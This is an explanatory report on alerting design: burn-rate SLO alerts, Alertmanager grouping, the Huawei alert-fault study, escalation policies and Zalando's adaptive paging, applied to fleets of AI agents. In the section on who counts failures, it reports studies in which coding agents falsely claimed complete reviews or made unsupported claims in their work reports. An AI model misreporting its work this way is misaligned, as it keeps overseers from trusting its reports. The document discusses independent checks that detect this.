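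Against Google's advice, SoundCloud added a waiting time to every alert, from two minutes for the fastest page to an hour for tickets. A service that has just started to receive traffic has almost no history, so a brief burst of errors dominates every window and, without the wait, would trigger all the alerts at once. Even a large service can therefore have the low-traffic problem for a few minutes after a launch. The wait delays the fastest page by only two minutes. A total outage crosses the threshold for the one-hour window in 52 seconds, and the page follows in just under three minutes.

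SoundCloud's experience also shows the limits of artificial traffic. Its probes play a test track, which may play even when a recording that has just gone viral won't. The probes also take too long to detect a low error rate. The company uses them to check whether it met its monthly goals and doesn't page anyone based on their results.

SoundCloud reports success without figures, but Zalando measured its results. After Zalando moved to paired windows and burn rates, its reliability department tested the whole system on its own services for three months. Alves reports that false alarms fell from 56% of alerts to none and that the number of alerts fell from two a day to about one a week, without a missed incident that mattered to users. Burn rates don't explain all of the improvement, because the department also switched off more than 30 older alerts during the trial, and the people testing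 the system had also built it. Shifts became so calm that the engineers worried about losing practice and began to hold regular drills.

Managing these rules takes some work when a company has many services, so Google advises against choosing windows and burn rates for each one. Instead, it sorts requests into a few classes by importance and gives each class a standard target. Dedesko and Mariani (2025), in *How to implement multi-window, multi-burn-rate alerts with Grafana Cloud*, generate the alerts from templates, so developers fill in only a few values.

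### A fleet that does 500 tasks a day

Suppose a company's agents do 500 tasks a day and it wants 98% of them to succeed. Over 30 days that is 15,000 tasks and a budget of 300 failures. Google's burn rates translate as follows:

| Window | Tasks in an average window | Error rate that triggers the rule | Failures needed | Sent as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21 | 28.8% | About 6 | Page |
| 6 hours | 125 | 12% | About 15 | Page |
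| 3 days | 1,500 | 2% | About 30 | Ticket |

If each of the hour's 21 tasks had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of six or more failures would be about three in a million. The six failures therefore almost certainly share a cause, such as an expired credential or a faulty tool, and one repair may fix them all. That makes the page worth sending if the work is urgent.

The company would have to lengthen the method's short window and allow for traffic that is likely to be uneven. Five minutes contain fewer than two tasks on average, so the short window shows little more than whether a task has just failed. Half an hour would work better. If 450 of the tasks run in an eight-hour working day, the percentage rule requires 17 failures in an hour to page someone during the day, but only one at night, when about three tasks run each hour. Stark's method would set the threshold at about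 six failures an hour, day and night.

The three-day rule can catch a problem too slight for anyone to notice in a single task. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent and related products to three changes, all resolved by April 20, 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal tests missed all three, partly because they were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changed prompts. If a similar change raised the fleet's failure rate from 1% to 4%, the burn rate would be 2, which would open a ticket after about a day but not page anyone.

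### Who counts the failures

Some agent failures are as easy to count as failed web requests, which the server records itself. Bloomberg (2025) presented a 99.9% success target for a language-model service, where a request succeeds unless it returns a server error. OpenSearch's *SLOs* documents a tool that turns a similar target for AI calls into burn-rate alerts. In data from thousands of organisations, Datadog found that around 5% of requests to AI models fail, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. With a 99.9% target, a 5% error rate is a burn rate of 50 and would exhaust the month's error budget in about 14 hours.

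But an agent can recover from a failed call or get a wrong answer from a successful one. The fleet's target concerns finished tasks, and the easiest way to track those is through the agents' own reports, which are unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

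In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents admit to unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent didn't open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

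If the fleet's agents reported only a fifth of their failures, an hour in which all 21 tasks failed would yield about four reported failures, too few to trigger the one-hour rule. File reviews may not be typical of other work, but the company needs a count that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports. It could use tests that the agents can't change, or record how often people reject or undo the agents' work. Software can also compare each report with the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, which scored 93% on a measure that combines precision and recall, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

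### One person with five tasks a day

A freelance developer who gives an agent five tasks a day has 150 tasks a month. With the same 98% target, the budget is three failures, so one failure uses a third of it. If the failed task was the only one in its hour, the burn rate for that hour is 50. The same failure also triggers the six-hour and three-day rules. The developer would get a page for every failed task, which is what error budgets are supposed to prevent.

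The monthly totals are also weak evidence of how reliable the agent is. If it fails exactly 2% of the time, it will exceed its budget by chance in about one month out of three. The decline that triggered a ticket for the fleet would give the developer roughly one extra failure a week, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Google's remedies help only in part. The developer could run test tasks with known answers every morning to detect an expired credential or a serious decline in the model. The agent's vendor could detect smaller declines by pooling results from many customers. The agent could retry a failed task before reporting it. Lowering the target to 90% would allow 15 failures a month, but the one-hour percentage rule could then never fire. None of these remedies would show whether today's invoice program calculates tax correctly.

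Google acknowledges that a business may want to investigate every failure if its requests are valuable, happen once and aren't retried. In that case, Google says, an error-budget alert comes too late. Much of the developer's work fits that description, so each result needs its own check before anyone relies on it.

### Which messages a rate can handle

An error budget also counts every failure equally. If one of the fleet's 300 permitted failures is a deleted table of customer records, it uses a third of a percent of the budget and triggers no alert. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a good average.

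*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a single budget for agents' decisions that counts policy breaches and actions outside an agent's permitted scope alongside ordinary failures. Agents would gain autonomy while enough of the budget remained and face more human review as it ran down. Tying supervision to measured results makes sense for ordinary failures, but a severe breach would use up little of a large fleet's budget. Human reviewers would also have the most work when the agents were failing most, so the company would need enough reviewers for its worst weeks.

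Rate rules therefore suit frequent, similar failures that software can count and that do little harm one at a time. The other messages need individual decisions, although their numbers can still be informative:

| Message from an agent | How to handle it |
|---|---|
| A tool or model call failed | Rate rule across the fleet, since the agent can usually retry |
| A task failed an independent check | Rate rule for a large fleet; individual review for one person's few tasks |
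| A task is finished | Individual check if someone will rely on the result; spot checks for routine work, with the errors counted towards the rate |
| A question | Individual answer; a sudden rise in questions across the fleet may reveal a shared cause |
| A request to approve an irreversible action | Individual decision before the action, however rare such requests are |
| An agent broke a fixed safety limit | Alert at the first occurrence, outside the error budget |

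## Merging duplicate and related alerts: Prometheus Alertmanager and the Huawei Cloud study

A bad outage at the online shop can trigger several burn-rate alerts at once, along with alerts for payments, order emails and the database. Alertmanager, the open-source program that handles alerts for Prometheus users, drops repeats, combines related alerts and sends the few resulting messages by email, chat or a paging service. Rampke (2021), in *Question regarding Loadbalanced Alertmanager Clusters*, describes the design goal as sending a notification in all possible circumstances and, if possible, only one. If parts of the system lose contact with each other, the engineer should still get the page, but may get it twice.

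### How Alertmanager recognises a duplicate

Each alert has two sets of named values. *Labels* identify the alert, and *annotations* hold information for the reader, such as a summary or a link to a playbook. The shop's checkout alert might have the labels alertname=CheckoutFailing and region=europe, and an annotation that reads "10% of checkout requests are failing". Two alerts are duplicates if all their labels match, even if their annotations differ. According to Prometheus' *Sending alerts*, Alertmanager keeps only the annotations it received last.

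Duplicates are normal, because Prometheus keeps sending an alert while the problem lasts. Any other program that sends alerts should do the same, usually every 30 seconds to three minutes. According to Prometheus' *Alerts API*, each alert has an end time. If the sender leaves it out, Alertmanager sets it to five minutes after the latest copy arrived, by default, and treats the problem as solved once that time passes.

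This can confuse people who connect their own programs. In Shambu's *Troubleshooting Duplicate Alerts in Prometheus' Alertmanager*, a developer's program posted each alert once, but colleagues complained that every message appeared twice in their chat channel, ten minutes apart. The second message was an automatic notice that the alert had ended.

### Routes and groups

Prometheus' *Configuration* describes how Alertmanager decides where an alert goes by passing it down a tree of routes. Every alert starts at the top and goes to the first branch whose conditions match its labels, unless Alertmanager is configured to try the neighbouring branches too. If no branch matches, the settings at the current point in the tree apply. In the documentation's example, database alerts go to the database team's pager, alerts labelled for the frontend team go to that team's pager, and a default receiver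 gets the rest.

Within a route, Alertmanager groups alerts that have the same values for certain labels, which the engineers choose. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* gives the example of a network fault that cuts off half the copies of a service from their database. Each copy triggers its own alert, so hundreds reach Alertmanager together. If the engineers group by cluster and alert name, they get one page that lists every affected copy. Brazil (2019), a Prometheus developer, explained to a user that deduplication instead compares all the labels.

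Engineers can easily group alerts by too few labels or too many. By default, Alertmanager uses no labels (pkg.go.dev, *dispatch*, 2026), which puts every alert on a route into a single group. A full disk and a failed payment would then arrive in the same message. Grouping by every label gives each alert its own message. Grafana's version has a default between these two, grouping by the alert rule's name and folder unless the user changes the setting (Grafana, *Group alert notifications*).

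### The three timers

| Timer | Default | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Group wait | 30 seconds | The delay before the first message about a new group |
| Group interval | 5 minutes | How often Alertmanager then checks the group for changes |
| Repeat interval | 4 hours | The time before a reminder if nothing has changed |

The 30-second group wait gives related alerts time to arrive. If a problem ends within that time, Alertmanager sends nothing about it. An alert that misses the first message waits for the next five-minute check. Robust Perception's *What's the difference between group_interval, group_wait, and repeat_interval* explains that the message sent at that check lists every alert still firing in the group, not just the new ones. If no alert has started or ended since the last check, Alertmanager repeats the previous message only after four hours.

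A shorter group wait gets the first message out sooner, but the message may be incomplete. The documentation's example cuts the wait to 10 seconds for the database pager and leaves it at 30 for the other routes.

### Muting alerts

*Inhibition* mutes one alert while another is firing. For instance, if a whole cluster of servers is unreachable, engineers don't need a separate message about each server. An inhibition rule specifies the alert that does the muting, the alerts to mute, and the labels that must match between them, which in this example is the cluster name.

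A forgotten label can make such a rule mute unrelated alerts. Alertmanager treats a missing label as an empty value, so two alerts that both lack a cluster name count as having the same one. If the shop's engineers left that label off all their alerts, a failure of the European cluster would also mute alerts about servers in America. Grafana warns that careless inhibition rules can silently suppress alerts, and recommends other ways of muting for most purposes.

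One of these is a *silence*, which mutes all alerts with certain labels for a set period. An engineer might create one before a planned repair. Engineers can also mute a route at fixed times, such as nights and holidays.

### Twelve agents and one expired credential

Suppose the credential for the shop's test servers expires when all twelve of Ines's agents need it. The agents hit the error at even intervals between 14:00:00 and 14:00:40. The software that runs them sends an alert for each agent, labelled with the type of problem, the name of the credential and the agent's number, and keeps sending these alerts until the credential works again. Alertmanager groups the alerts by type of problem and credential, and uses its default timers.

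| Time | What Ines receives |
|---|---|
| 14:00:30 | A message listing nine blocked agents |
| 14:05:30 | A message listing all twelve |
| 18:05:30 | A reminder, if she hasn't renewed the credential |

The second message doesn't help Ines much, because renewing the credential frees all the agents whether she knows of nine or twelve. With a group wait of one minute, she would have received one complete message at 14:01:00. Even a five-minute wait would add less than an hour of idle time in total across the twelve agents, which is reasonable if no customer is affected.

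The outcome is worse if the software sends each alert only once, as it would a chat message. The first nine alerts have expired by 14:05:30, so the second message shows only three agents as blocked, and the other three alerts expire within the next ten seconds. All twelve agents are still idle, but Ines gets no reminder at 18:05:30. If she has switched on notices for alerts that have ended, Alertmanager sends her one at 14:10:30 saying that the problem is over.

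Muting a route at night has the same flaw. A question that an agent sends once at 01:00 expires at 01:05, and Ines never sees it. Alertmanager tracks conditions that last until someone fixes them, so anyone who uses it for agents' questions has to keep each question active until a person answers it.

The choice of labels also changes what Ines receives:

| Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|
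| Alertmanager also groups by agent number | Twelve messages between 14:00:30 and 14:01:10 |
| The alerts don't include the agent's number | One message at 14:00:30, with the text of whichever alert came last and no sign that twelve agents have stopped |
| A separate check on the credential produces an alert that inhibits the agents' alerts | One message about the credential, if the check detects the problem before 14:00:30 |

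### What Huawei's engineers found wrong with their alerts

Alertmanager depends on the labels and rules that engineers give it. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined how these labels and rules go wrong at Huawei Cloud. The study covered more than 4 million alerts over two years, from a system of 11 cloud services made up of 192 smaller programs. The alerts came from 2,010 "alert strategies", the study's term for a rule together with the text, severity and recipient of its alerts. The researchers also surveyed 18 on-call engineers, of whom ten had more than three years' experience and three had less than one year.

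The researchers looked for faults in individual strategies by calculating the average time engineers took to process each strategy's alerts, then examining the slowest 30% of strategies. They looked for faults that arise when many alerts come together by examining every hour in which one region produced more than 200 alerts, their estimate of the most a team can handle. They also searched two years of incident reports. They found seven candidate faults. Two experienced engineers judged each one, with a third to settle disagreements, and six remained.

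| Fault | Example | Engineers' view of its effect on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name or description | "Instance x is abnormal" | All 18 saw an effect, and 11 called it high |
| Misleading severity | A label that nobody changed after the service learned to tolerate the fault | 16 saw an effect |
| Improper or outdated rule | An alert for high processor use that customers don't notice | 13 called the effect high |
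| Transient and toggling alerts | An alert that soon clears itself, or keeps switching on and off | 17 saw an effect |
| Repeating alerts | One rule that fires again and again for hours | 17 saw an effect |
| Cascading alerts | Alerts from every service that depends on a failed one | All 18 saw an effect |

The result for improper rules supports Ewaschuk's case for paging on symptoms.

Repeating and cascading alerts are the two collective faults, and both appear in *alert storms*. To count storms, the study used a lower threshold of more than 100 alerts from a region in an hour, and merged consecutive hours into one storm. Storms occurred weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said they caused great fatigue. One storm lasted from 07:00 to 11:59 and produced 2,751 alerts from 200 strategies. About 30% of each hour's alerts were the same lowest-severity warning about the number of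 processes in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. Grouping by alert name would have collected those repeats into one message, but it would not merge a cascade, because alerts from different services have different names.

The study illustrates a cascade with three alerts. At 06:36 a storage service reported a full disk, and two minutes later two database alerts reported that changes could not be saved. An engineer who knows that the database keeps its data on that storage service can guess that the full disk caused the database alerts. But the disk alert was labelled "major" and the database alerts "critical", so someone who worked through them in order of severity would start with the consequences.

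Huawei has a standard procedure for each alert, much like Google's playbooks, but only four of the 18 engineers found these procedures helpful overall, and none of the ten most experienced did. The procedures helped even less in an alert storm because each one covers a single alert.

### How the engineers cope with a storm

When there are few alerts, Huawei's engineers read them all and pick out the important ones. When there are too many, they do four things:

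- *Blocking*: they write rules that discard alerts with no useful information, such as ones that keep switching on and off. A silence in Alertmanager does this for a limited time.
- *Aggregation*: they combine duplicates that do contain information, and use the number of copies as a further clue. This is close to Alertmanager's grouping.
- *Correlation analysis*: they use known links between alerts, and a map of which services depend on which, to attach each alert to its probable source. They then investigate only the source. Inhibition is a simple version of this.
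- *Emerging alert detection*: they use a statistical model to find links between alerts that nobody has written down. The aim is to recognise the first few alerts of a slowly growing fault, such as a program that keeps using more memory, before the cascade starts. Alertmanager has no equivalent.

The engineers considered all four fairly effective, but they were relying on impressions because Huawei had no clear way to measure the results. The blocking and correlation rules also need revision whenever a service or its alerts change. An outdated blocking rule is hard to notice because all it does is keep certain alerts from appearing.

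Huawei also has guidelines meant to prevent bad alerts, which cover what to monitor, when to send an alert and how to present it. Engineers don't follow them strictly, although 16 of the 18 agreed that doing so would make diagnosis easier.

The study covers one company and has only 18 respondents, so a single answer changes a result by almost six percentage points, and the difference between 16 and 17 engineers is not meaningful. How the researchers chose candidates also affects what they could find. An excellent alert may take a long time to handle because the underlying fault is difficult. A useless alert that engineers dismiss in seconds would not be among the slowest 30%, and a rule that repeats itself only in quiet hours would never push a region past 200 alerts. The study also doesn't report what share of the 2,010 strategies has each fault. It is good evidence that these faults make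 the work harder, but another company can't use it to decide which one to fix first.

### Newer systems filter first and use language models afterwards

In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) automate much of what Huawei's engineers did by hand. They describe a system at an internet company they call Company-X. Several of them work for Tencent, which also sponsored the study. More than 70% of Company-X's systems produce at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produce tens of thousands a day without any failure.

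The system's first stage removes noise. It adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and trains a model to identify which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. An alert that is nearly always present is probably noise. The model also compares alerts by their labels, after replacing values such as machine identifiers with a placeholder so that the same fault on two machines looks the same.

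In tests on four of the company's services, this stage removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts, while the common practice of keeping only the most severe alerts removed about 84% to 85%. Without the placeholders, this stage removed only 88% to 90%. On a large gaming platform, it cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000. It scored 0.92 out of 1 there for identifying critical alerts, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

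Yu and colleagues used a smaller model for this stage because a language model would cost too much and respond too slowly. The smaller model processes a minute's alerts in less than a fifth of a second. A language model then receives the remaining alerts, together with internal documents and past incident records. It determines whether anyone needs to act and, if so, writes one summary with a probable cause and a suggested repair. In a test on the gaming data, it was right about the need for action 98.5% of the time and about the cause 90.5% of the time. Without the documents, those figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%.

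The average time to recover from a failure on the gaming platform dropped from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other improvements may have contributed.

The third stage uses language models to suggest changes to the alert rules, and engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 suggestions. They accepted about four in five suggestions to merge rules that did the same job, but only about one in ten suggestions to add a time condition, such as ignoring an alert during nightly restarts. The models were evidently better at identifying redundant rules than at identifying when an alert is harmless.

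A laboratory test in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) supports the same division of work. Sending every alert through a language model caused substantial delays and did not improve results on the types of alert that fixed rules already covered. Safety checks also had to intervene in the model's output every time. The researchers still see a use for language models on unfamiliar alerts and scattered evidence. COLA, a system described in the review *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), combines statistical links between alerts with a language model that consults the company's standard procedures.

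Other companies use language models to investigate alerts without grouping them. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that agents at Adobe's online-shopping platform cut the average time needed to understand an alert by 90%.

AlertGuardian's noise filter would be a poor choice for agents' messages because it removes constant alerts. If nobody answers a blocked agent, its question stays active for hours or days, and the filter could eventually remove it.

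### Duplicates in free text

Alertmanager ignores an alert's text when it looks for duplicates, but an agent may provide only text. Three of Ines's agents might report the expired credential as "Credential expired", "Access to test servers denied" and "Urgent: cannot run tests". If the software used those titles as alert names and grouped by name, she would get three messages.

The developers of Linux already have this problem with security reports that people produce with AI tools. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), says reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026. Most of the new reports are correct, but duplicates now arrive every day, with different people reporting the same bug. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has called the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People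 spend their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug was fixed weeks ago.

The project now requires people to publicly report bugs they find with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. People outside a private list can't check it to see whether a bug is already known. Ines could similarly give her agents a shared list of open problems to check before they send anything. The second agent to need the credential would find the problem on the list and add its own number to the entry. Two agents that hit the error within a second of each other might each create an entry, so some merging would still be necessary.

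For failed tool calls, the software that runs the agents can avoid the wording problem by using the error code, the name of the credential and the agent's number as labels. It has these regardless of what the agent writes.

A question has no error code, so its subject has to be inferred from the text. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance does this for the thousands of support tickets that customers of its cloud platform, Volcano Engine, write each day. A language model first decides whether a ticket needs escalation and to which kind of specialist. It then summarises only the specific issue and the product involved. Another model converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software looks for the closest match among tickets that have already been escalated. Engineers can then handle differently worded reports of the same outage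 as one problem.

### Questions that look alike but need different answers

Merging works for ByteDance's outages because one repair helps every customer who reported the fault, and the same is true of the expired credential. An agent's question is different because the answer goes back to the agent and determines what it does next.

Suppose Agent 3 asks which time zone to use in the order export, and Agent 8 asks which to use in delivery emails. The summaries would be very similar. Ines may want the shop's time in the export, for the accounts department, and the customer's time in the emails. If the software merged the questions and sent both agents her first answer, one of them would produce wrong dates without raising an error.

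Merging approval requests is even riskier. Two agents might each ask to delete an unused table called customers_old, one on a test server and the other in the live database. A merged summary could easily leave out where each table is, and a single click would then approve both deletions.

A missed duplicate costs Ines a few seconds, while a false match could cost the shop its customer records. The software should therefore merge less readily as the consequences of an answer grow:

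| Message | Safe way to combine it |
|---|---|
| Failed tool calls with the same error code and credential | Merge into one message with a list of affected agents |
| Questions with similar wording | Show side by side, and let Ines choose whether one answer applies to both |
| Approval requests | Keep separate unless the exact command and its target are identical |

### Huawei's faults in agents' own messages

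Agents can write alerts as unhelpful as the ones Huawei's engineers complained about. "Task blocked" is no more useful than "Instance x is abnormal". Ines could require every message to state what has stopped, which system is involved and what she has to decide. An agent can also get the severity wrong because it may know nothing about Ines's other work, so it is safer to set the severity with a fixed rule.

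Agents are also likely to send repeats. An agent that retries a failed call every few minutes may describe each failure in new words, so a check for identical text would miss the repeats. It may also ask the same question again if its earlier conversation no longer fits in the model's working memory. The closest thing to a toggling alert is a question that the agent later answers for itself. Alertmanager's group wait would stop that message only if the agent withdrew the question within 30 seconds.

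Outdated rules are more often the owner's fault. Ines may have told her agents to ask before changing the test database, then forgotten the instruction after the shop began restoring that database every night. The agents would keep asking for permission even though the nightly restore now undoes any change they make.

Cascades are the hardest to detect from the messages alone. If Agent 5 needs a file from Agent 4, and Agent 4 is waiting for the credential, Agent 5 may report only that the file is missing. Comparing the wording of messages would not connect that report to the credential. The software could connect them if it recorded which tasks depend on which, as Huawei's engineers do with their map of services. Without such a record, Ines might look for a file that doesn't exist yet.

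## Severity levels and escalation policies: Evernote's scheme and the paging services

Once software has merged an outage's alerts into one message, a team still has to decide how quickly someone must respond and whom to try next if that person doesn't. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, had to rethink these decisions after it moved thousands of servers to Google's cloud in 70 days. It used to alert on a few lost network packets, because in its own data centres they reliably meant that a machine was about to fail. Such small faults are normal in a cloud, so Evernote wrote SLOs, based its alerts on what users notice, and sorted its monitoring events with a scheme that Google published in its 2018 workbook.

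### Three priorities and three severities

Every event at Evernote gets one of three priorities:

| Priority | What belongs there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A problem that affects an SLO and that someone can act on immediately | The on-call engineer gets a page |
| P2 | A problem that customers generally don't see, or that is very limited | The team gets an email and deals with it the next business day |
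| P3 | Information only, such as data for planning capacity | It appears on a dashboard or in an email that needs no reply |

The engineer who receives a P1 page rates the incident's severity from 1 to 3, based on how badly it affects users. At severity 1, Evernote pages an incident manager, chooses people to take notes and handle communication, and later shares a postmortem across the company. At severity 2 or 3, the on-call engineer manages the incident without this team and writes a shorter postmortem.

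Priority and severity are separate because they depend on different information. Software has to assign the priority within seconds, based only on which rule fired. Severity depends on how many users the fault affects, which may take a person several minutes to find out. When the online shop's checkout alert fires, the engineer may discover that nobody can pay, or that only one old type of gift card has stopped working. Both problems may justify a page, but only the failure of all payments justifies an incident team. A wrong severity 1 also wakes several people, while a wrong P1 wakes one engineer.

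PagerDuty, which sells a paging service, uses a single scale instead. In its *Severity Levels*, levels 1 and 2 start a major incident response, level 3 urgently pages the team that owns the service, level 4 pages it less urgently, and level 5 opens a ticket. One scale is easier to remember, but someone has to choose a level before anyone has investigated, and engineers have to correct it as they learn more.

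Evernote keeps a finite list of criteria for severity 1 to make the responder's decision as simple as possible. The responder may be alone and half awake, and a few yes-or-no questions are easier to answer than a question about the whole business. PagerDuty tells its staff to choose the higher level when in doubt and leave any debate for the postmortem. It also recommends numeric criteria, such as the percentage of users affected. The shop might declare severity 1 whenever more than 5% of payments have failed for ten minutes. No list covers every disaster, so any PagerDuty employee can also call for a major incident response even if the incident meets no specific criterion.

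Evernote reports more sleep and less time chasing passing faults, but gives no figures. It introduced SLO-based alerts along with the priorities, and those alerts could explain much of the improvement.

### What each response time demands of the engineer

A page also needs a deadline. Google's examples show how much the deadline affects the engineer's life:

| Problem | Response time | What it demands |
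|---|---|---|
| A network outage that costs revenue | 5 minutes | A charged, logged-in laptop with a connection within arm's reach at all times; no travel; close coordination with the secondary |
| A stuck system for processing customer orders in batches | 30 minutes | The engineer can run a quick errand or make a short commute without cover from the secondary |
| Failing database backups for a service that hasn't launched | Working hours | Nothing outside work |

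Great Circle, which teaches incident response, reported in 2018 that Google paid engineers for on-call hours outside their working day at 33% of their normal rate for a 30-minute response and 66% for a 5-minute one. Google capped this extra pay at 15% of base salary. A week has 128 hours outside a 40-hour working week, so an engineer on call for a whole week at 33% earns about 42 hours' pay, slightly more than a normal week's salary. To stay within the cap, an engineer can take such a shift about one week in seven, or one in fourteen at 66%.

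The faster response therefore needs twice as many people. These limits are stricter than the one week in four allowed in Google's 2016 book. Teams with sites in distant time zones can more easily combine the faster response with these limits, because more of their on-call hours fall within the working day.

### The life of a page

PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* explains how the software works through the list of people to contact. Suppose the shop uses PagerDuty with its existing policy, which tries the primary first, the secondary after five minutes and the head of engineering after fifteen. The broken checkout might then play out as follows:

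- *02:19, triggered.* PagerDuty contacts the primary immediately, and no setting can delay this first attempt. The primary has five minutes to acknowledge the page, resolve it or reassign it.
- *02:24, escalated.* The primary has slept through the call, so PagerDuty tries the secondary, who has ten minutes.
- *02:26, acknowledged.* The secondary takes the page and the escalation stops.
- *02:34, resolved.* The secondary reversed the update at 02:30. The alert has now cleared, which closes the page.

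The shop had to choose those time limits itself. PagerDuty's default is 30 minutes, so a service that can be down for only 13 minutes a quarter would miss its target before the secondary's phone rang. If nobody is on call at some step, the software skips to the next person.

An engineer can acknowledge a page and fall back asleep. PagerDuty can trigger the page again after a set time, but this is off by default, according to PagerDuty's *Configurable Service Settings*. In the paging service from the monitoring company Datadog, a reminder from the monitoring rule restarts the escalation of an acknowledged page at the step where it stopped, according to Datadog's *Pages*. An engineer who has seen a page but can't deal with it yet can snooze it, pausing the escalation for a chosen time without claiming the work.

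The choice of notification channels depends on how urgent the page is. For urgent pages, PagerDuty's *Notification Rules* suggests an immediate push notification to the engineer's phone and a call after one minute, followed at one-minute intervals by Slack, email and a text message. Datadog's *Notification Preferences* gives a similar sequence for urgent pages and suggests email alone for the rest. If people delete their notification rules before a holiday, PagerDuty still assigns them incidents but doesn't notify them, so it recommends arranging a replacement in the schedule instead.

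Low-urgency incidents in PagerDuty don't escalate, so they can go unread, as tickets can. To prevent this, a team can define its working hours and have PagerDuty raise every unacknowledged incident to high urgency when those hours begin. Bob, an AI operator that pages its maintainer, has colour-coded levels and quiet hours.

### When the list runs out

PagerDuty allows up to 20 steps in a policy and up to nine repeats of the whole policy. After the last repeat, the incident stays assigned to the last person and the notifications stop. *Escalation Policies*, from the paging service PagerTree, describes a "dropped" state for alerts that have exhausted every repeat and reassignment.

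Datadog's *Escalation Policies* describes an optional setting that marks a page as resolved if nobody has answered it by the end of the escalation list, so a resolved page may be one that nobody looked at. The setting can still be useful if the monitoring rule sends reminders, because a reminder about a resolved page creates a new page that starts again with the primary. If the page is still open after all its steps have run, a reminder repeats only the last step.

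Since July 2026, teams have also been able to add an AI agent to a step, according to PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026). The agent, Paige, checks logs and similar past incidents while PagerDuty contacts the engineer, which gives the engineer a head start. PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* says that Paige neither replaces a step nor delays a page, so an engineer still has to answer.

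### Three people or three channels

Suppose an escalation policy pages three people in turn, allowing five minutes for each, and each person independently has a 90% chance of answering in that time. All three miss a page with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Out of 1,000 pages, someone answers an average of 900 within five minutes, 990 within ten and 999 within fifteen.

Three channels to one person achieve much less. Suppose the person is too fast asleep to hear anything 8% of the time, and each channel independently fails to deliver 2% of the time:

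missed with one channel = 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.098

missed with three channels = 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02³ = 0.080

The two extra channels reduce missed pages only from 98 in 1,000 to 80, because all three channels have to wake the same person. They do almost eliminate delivery failures, such as those caused by a phone company outage, which is why PagerDuty recommends using several channels.

Colleagues can also be out of reach at the same time. If the paging service is down 1% of the time, the three people will all miss about 11 pages in 1,000 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001). A fourth person would reduce that only to about 10, so the shop would do better to set up a separate way of contacting the people it has.

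### How Zalando chooses which team to page

An escalation policy covers particular services, so a page has to start with the right service. That is difficult at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 200 software teams, where placing one order can require over 60 small programs. *Are We All on the Same Page?* (Mineiro, 2020), written by Zalando's head of reliability engineering at the time, describes two unsatisfactory arrangements. If every team alerts on its own program, a failure in accounting sets off dozens of alerts across the company. If the only alert is on failed orders, in line with Ewaschuk's preference for alerting on symptoms, the team that runs the customer-facing program gets paged for faults in other teams' programs.

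Zalando developed a third arrangement, *adaptive paging*, which dates to 2019 (Alves, 2021, *Tracing SRE's journey in Zalando*). It keeps the single alert on the symptom but uses request traces to choose which team to page. A trace records every operation that one customer request sets off, along with the program that carried it out and the operation that called it. Programs attach an error tag to operations that fail.

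In Mineiro's example, an alert fires because too many orders are failing. The software collects traces of failed orders and starts each one at the "place order" operation. The calls to take the payment and evaluate the risk have no error tag, but the call to accept the order does, so the software follows that branch. Only one operation below it failed, an account update in the accounting program. Nothing beneath the update failed, so the software treats it as the probable cause. After checking the other traces, it looks up which team runs the accounting program and pages only that team.

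Zalando had to work around several complications:

- If several branches contain errors, the software scores each possible cause and examines more traces. At worst it pages more than one team.
- If a program doesn't record traces, the operation that called it can name it as the suspect.
- If the suspected program has no on-call team, the page goes to the nearest suspect that has one.

The method needs agreement on which operations matter to the whole company. Alves explains that Zalando began with a list that engineers had drawn up for load tests before its Cyber Week sales. Each operation then had a senior manager accountable for its SLO. For "place order", this was the manager responsible for the checkout and sales order systems.

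Slow requests are harder to trace than failed ones because they carry no error tag. The software would have to compare each operation with its usual speed, which could delay the page. In 2022 Zalando was still holding back alerts on slow requests to avoid overloading the customer-facing teams. Asynchronous messaging between programs was also a problem, since the traces don't reliably show what caused what.

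Neither Mineiro nor Alves reports how often adaptive paging picks the right team. It can pick the wrong one, because the deepest error in a trace isn't always the original mistake. If the order program sends an impossible amount to the accounting program, which rejects it, the accounting team will get a page for the order program's fault.

Traces could help Ines by showing that the three agents that stopped at the expired credential all failed at the same call to the test servers. The software could then send one ticket to whoever manages those servers. It couldn't redirect the time zone question this way, because the answer depends on what Ines wants.

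### When the owner is the only responder

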